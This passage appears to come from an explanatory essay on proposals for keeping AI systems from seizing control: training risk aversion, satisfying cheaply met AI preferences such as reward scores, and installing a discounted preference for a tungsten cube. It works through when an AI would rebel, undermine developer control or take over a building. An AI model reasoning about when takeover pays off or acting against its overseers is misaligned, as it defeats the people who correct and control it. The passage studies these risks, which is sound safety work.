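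It is less clear whether training can produce such a system. Developers can offer small gambles in training, but not a real opportunity to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, avoids risk when the stakes are astronomical after being trained by various methods to avoid it when the stakes are low. Thornley and MacAskill report that in their initial experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. This is encouraging, but a small model's answers to questions about enormous gambles are weak evidence of what a far more capable model would do with a real opportunity.

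#### Satisfying cheap preferences

Alex Mallen (2026) made a related proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. Training may give an AI unintended desires that its developers could easily satisfy, such as a desire for a high score on each task. Mallen compares these desires to hunger. Almost anyone might steal to avoid starving, so a stable society makes sure people can eat without stealing. Developers could likewise give an AI the score it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

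To find the right reward, the developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive outcome it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. If all its unintended wants were inexpensive to satisfy, it would have no reason to rebel unless its chance of success was more than 0.99 times the probability it assigned to the developers keeping their promise. If it put that probability at 90%, it would need a better than 89% chance of success.

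Mallen says this could fail if the AI distrusts its developers, is very confident of winning, or has other wants that are hard to satisfy. The third case is the single open-ended preference again, and satisfying the easy wants could make it worse. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the easy part is met, the ambitious part determines what the AI does. The AI would still have some reason to hold back, because it would lose its reward if the developers caught it.

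It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It refused both options in one of two trials. In the other, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task. Mallen made the donation but was unsure how much to trust the answers.

*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving AI systems a simple preference, such as keeping a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Each year the cube stays there is worth 21% less than the year before, so half the total value comes from the first three years. Nothing an agent did in Andromeda could affect the cube for about five million years, and all the years after that are worth less than one part in 10^500,000 of the total,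 so no launch could be safe enough to justify the trip. The agent might still want to take over the building, because guards posted this year would protect most of the cube's remaining value.
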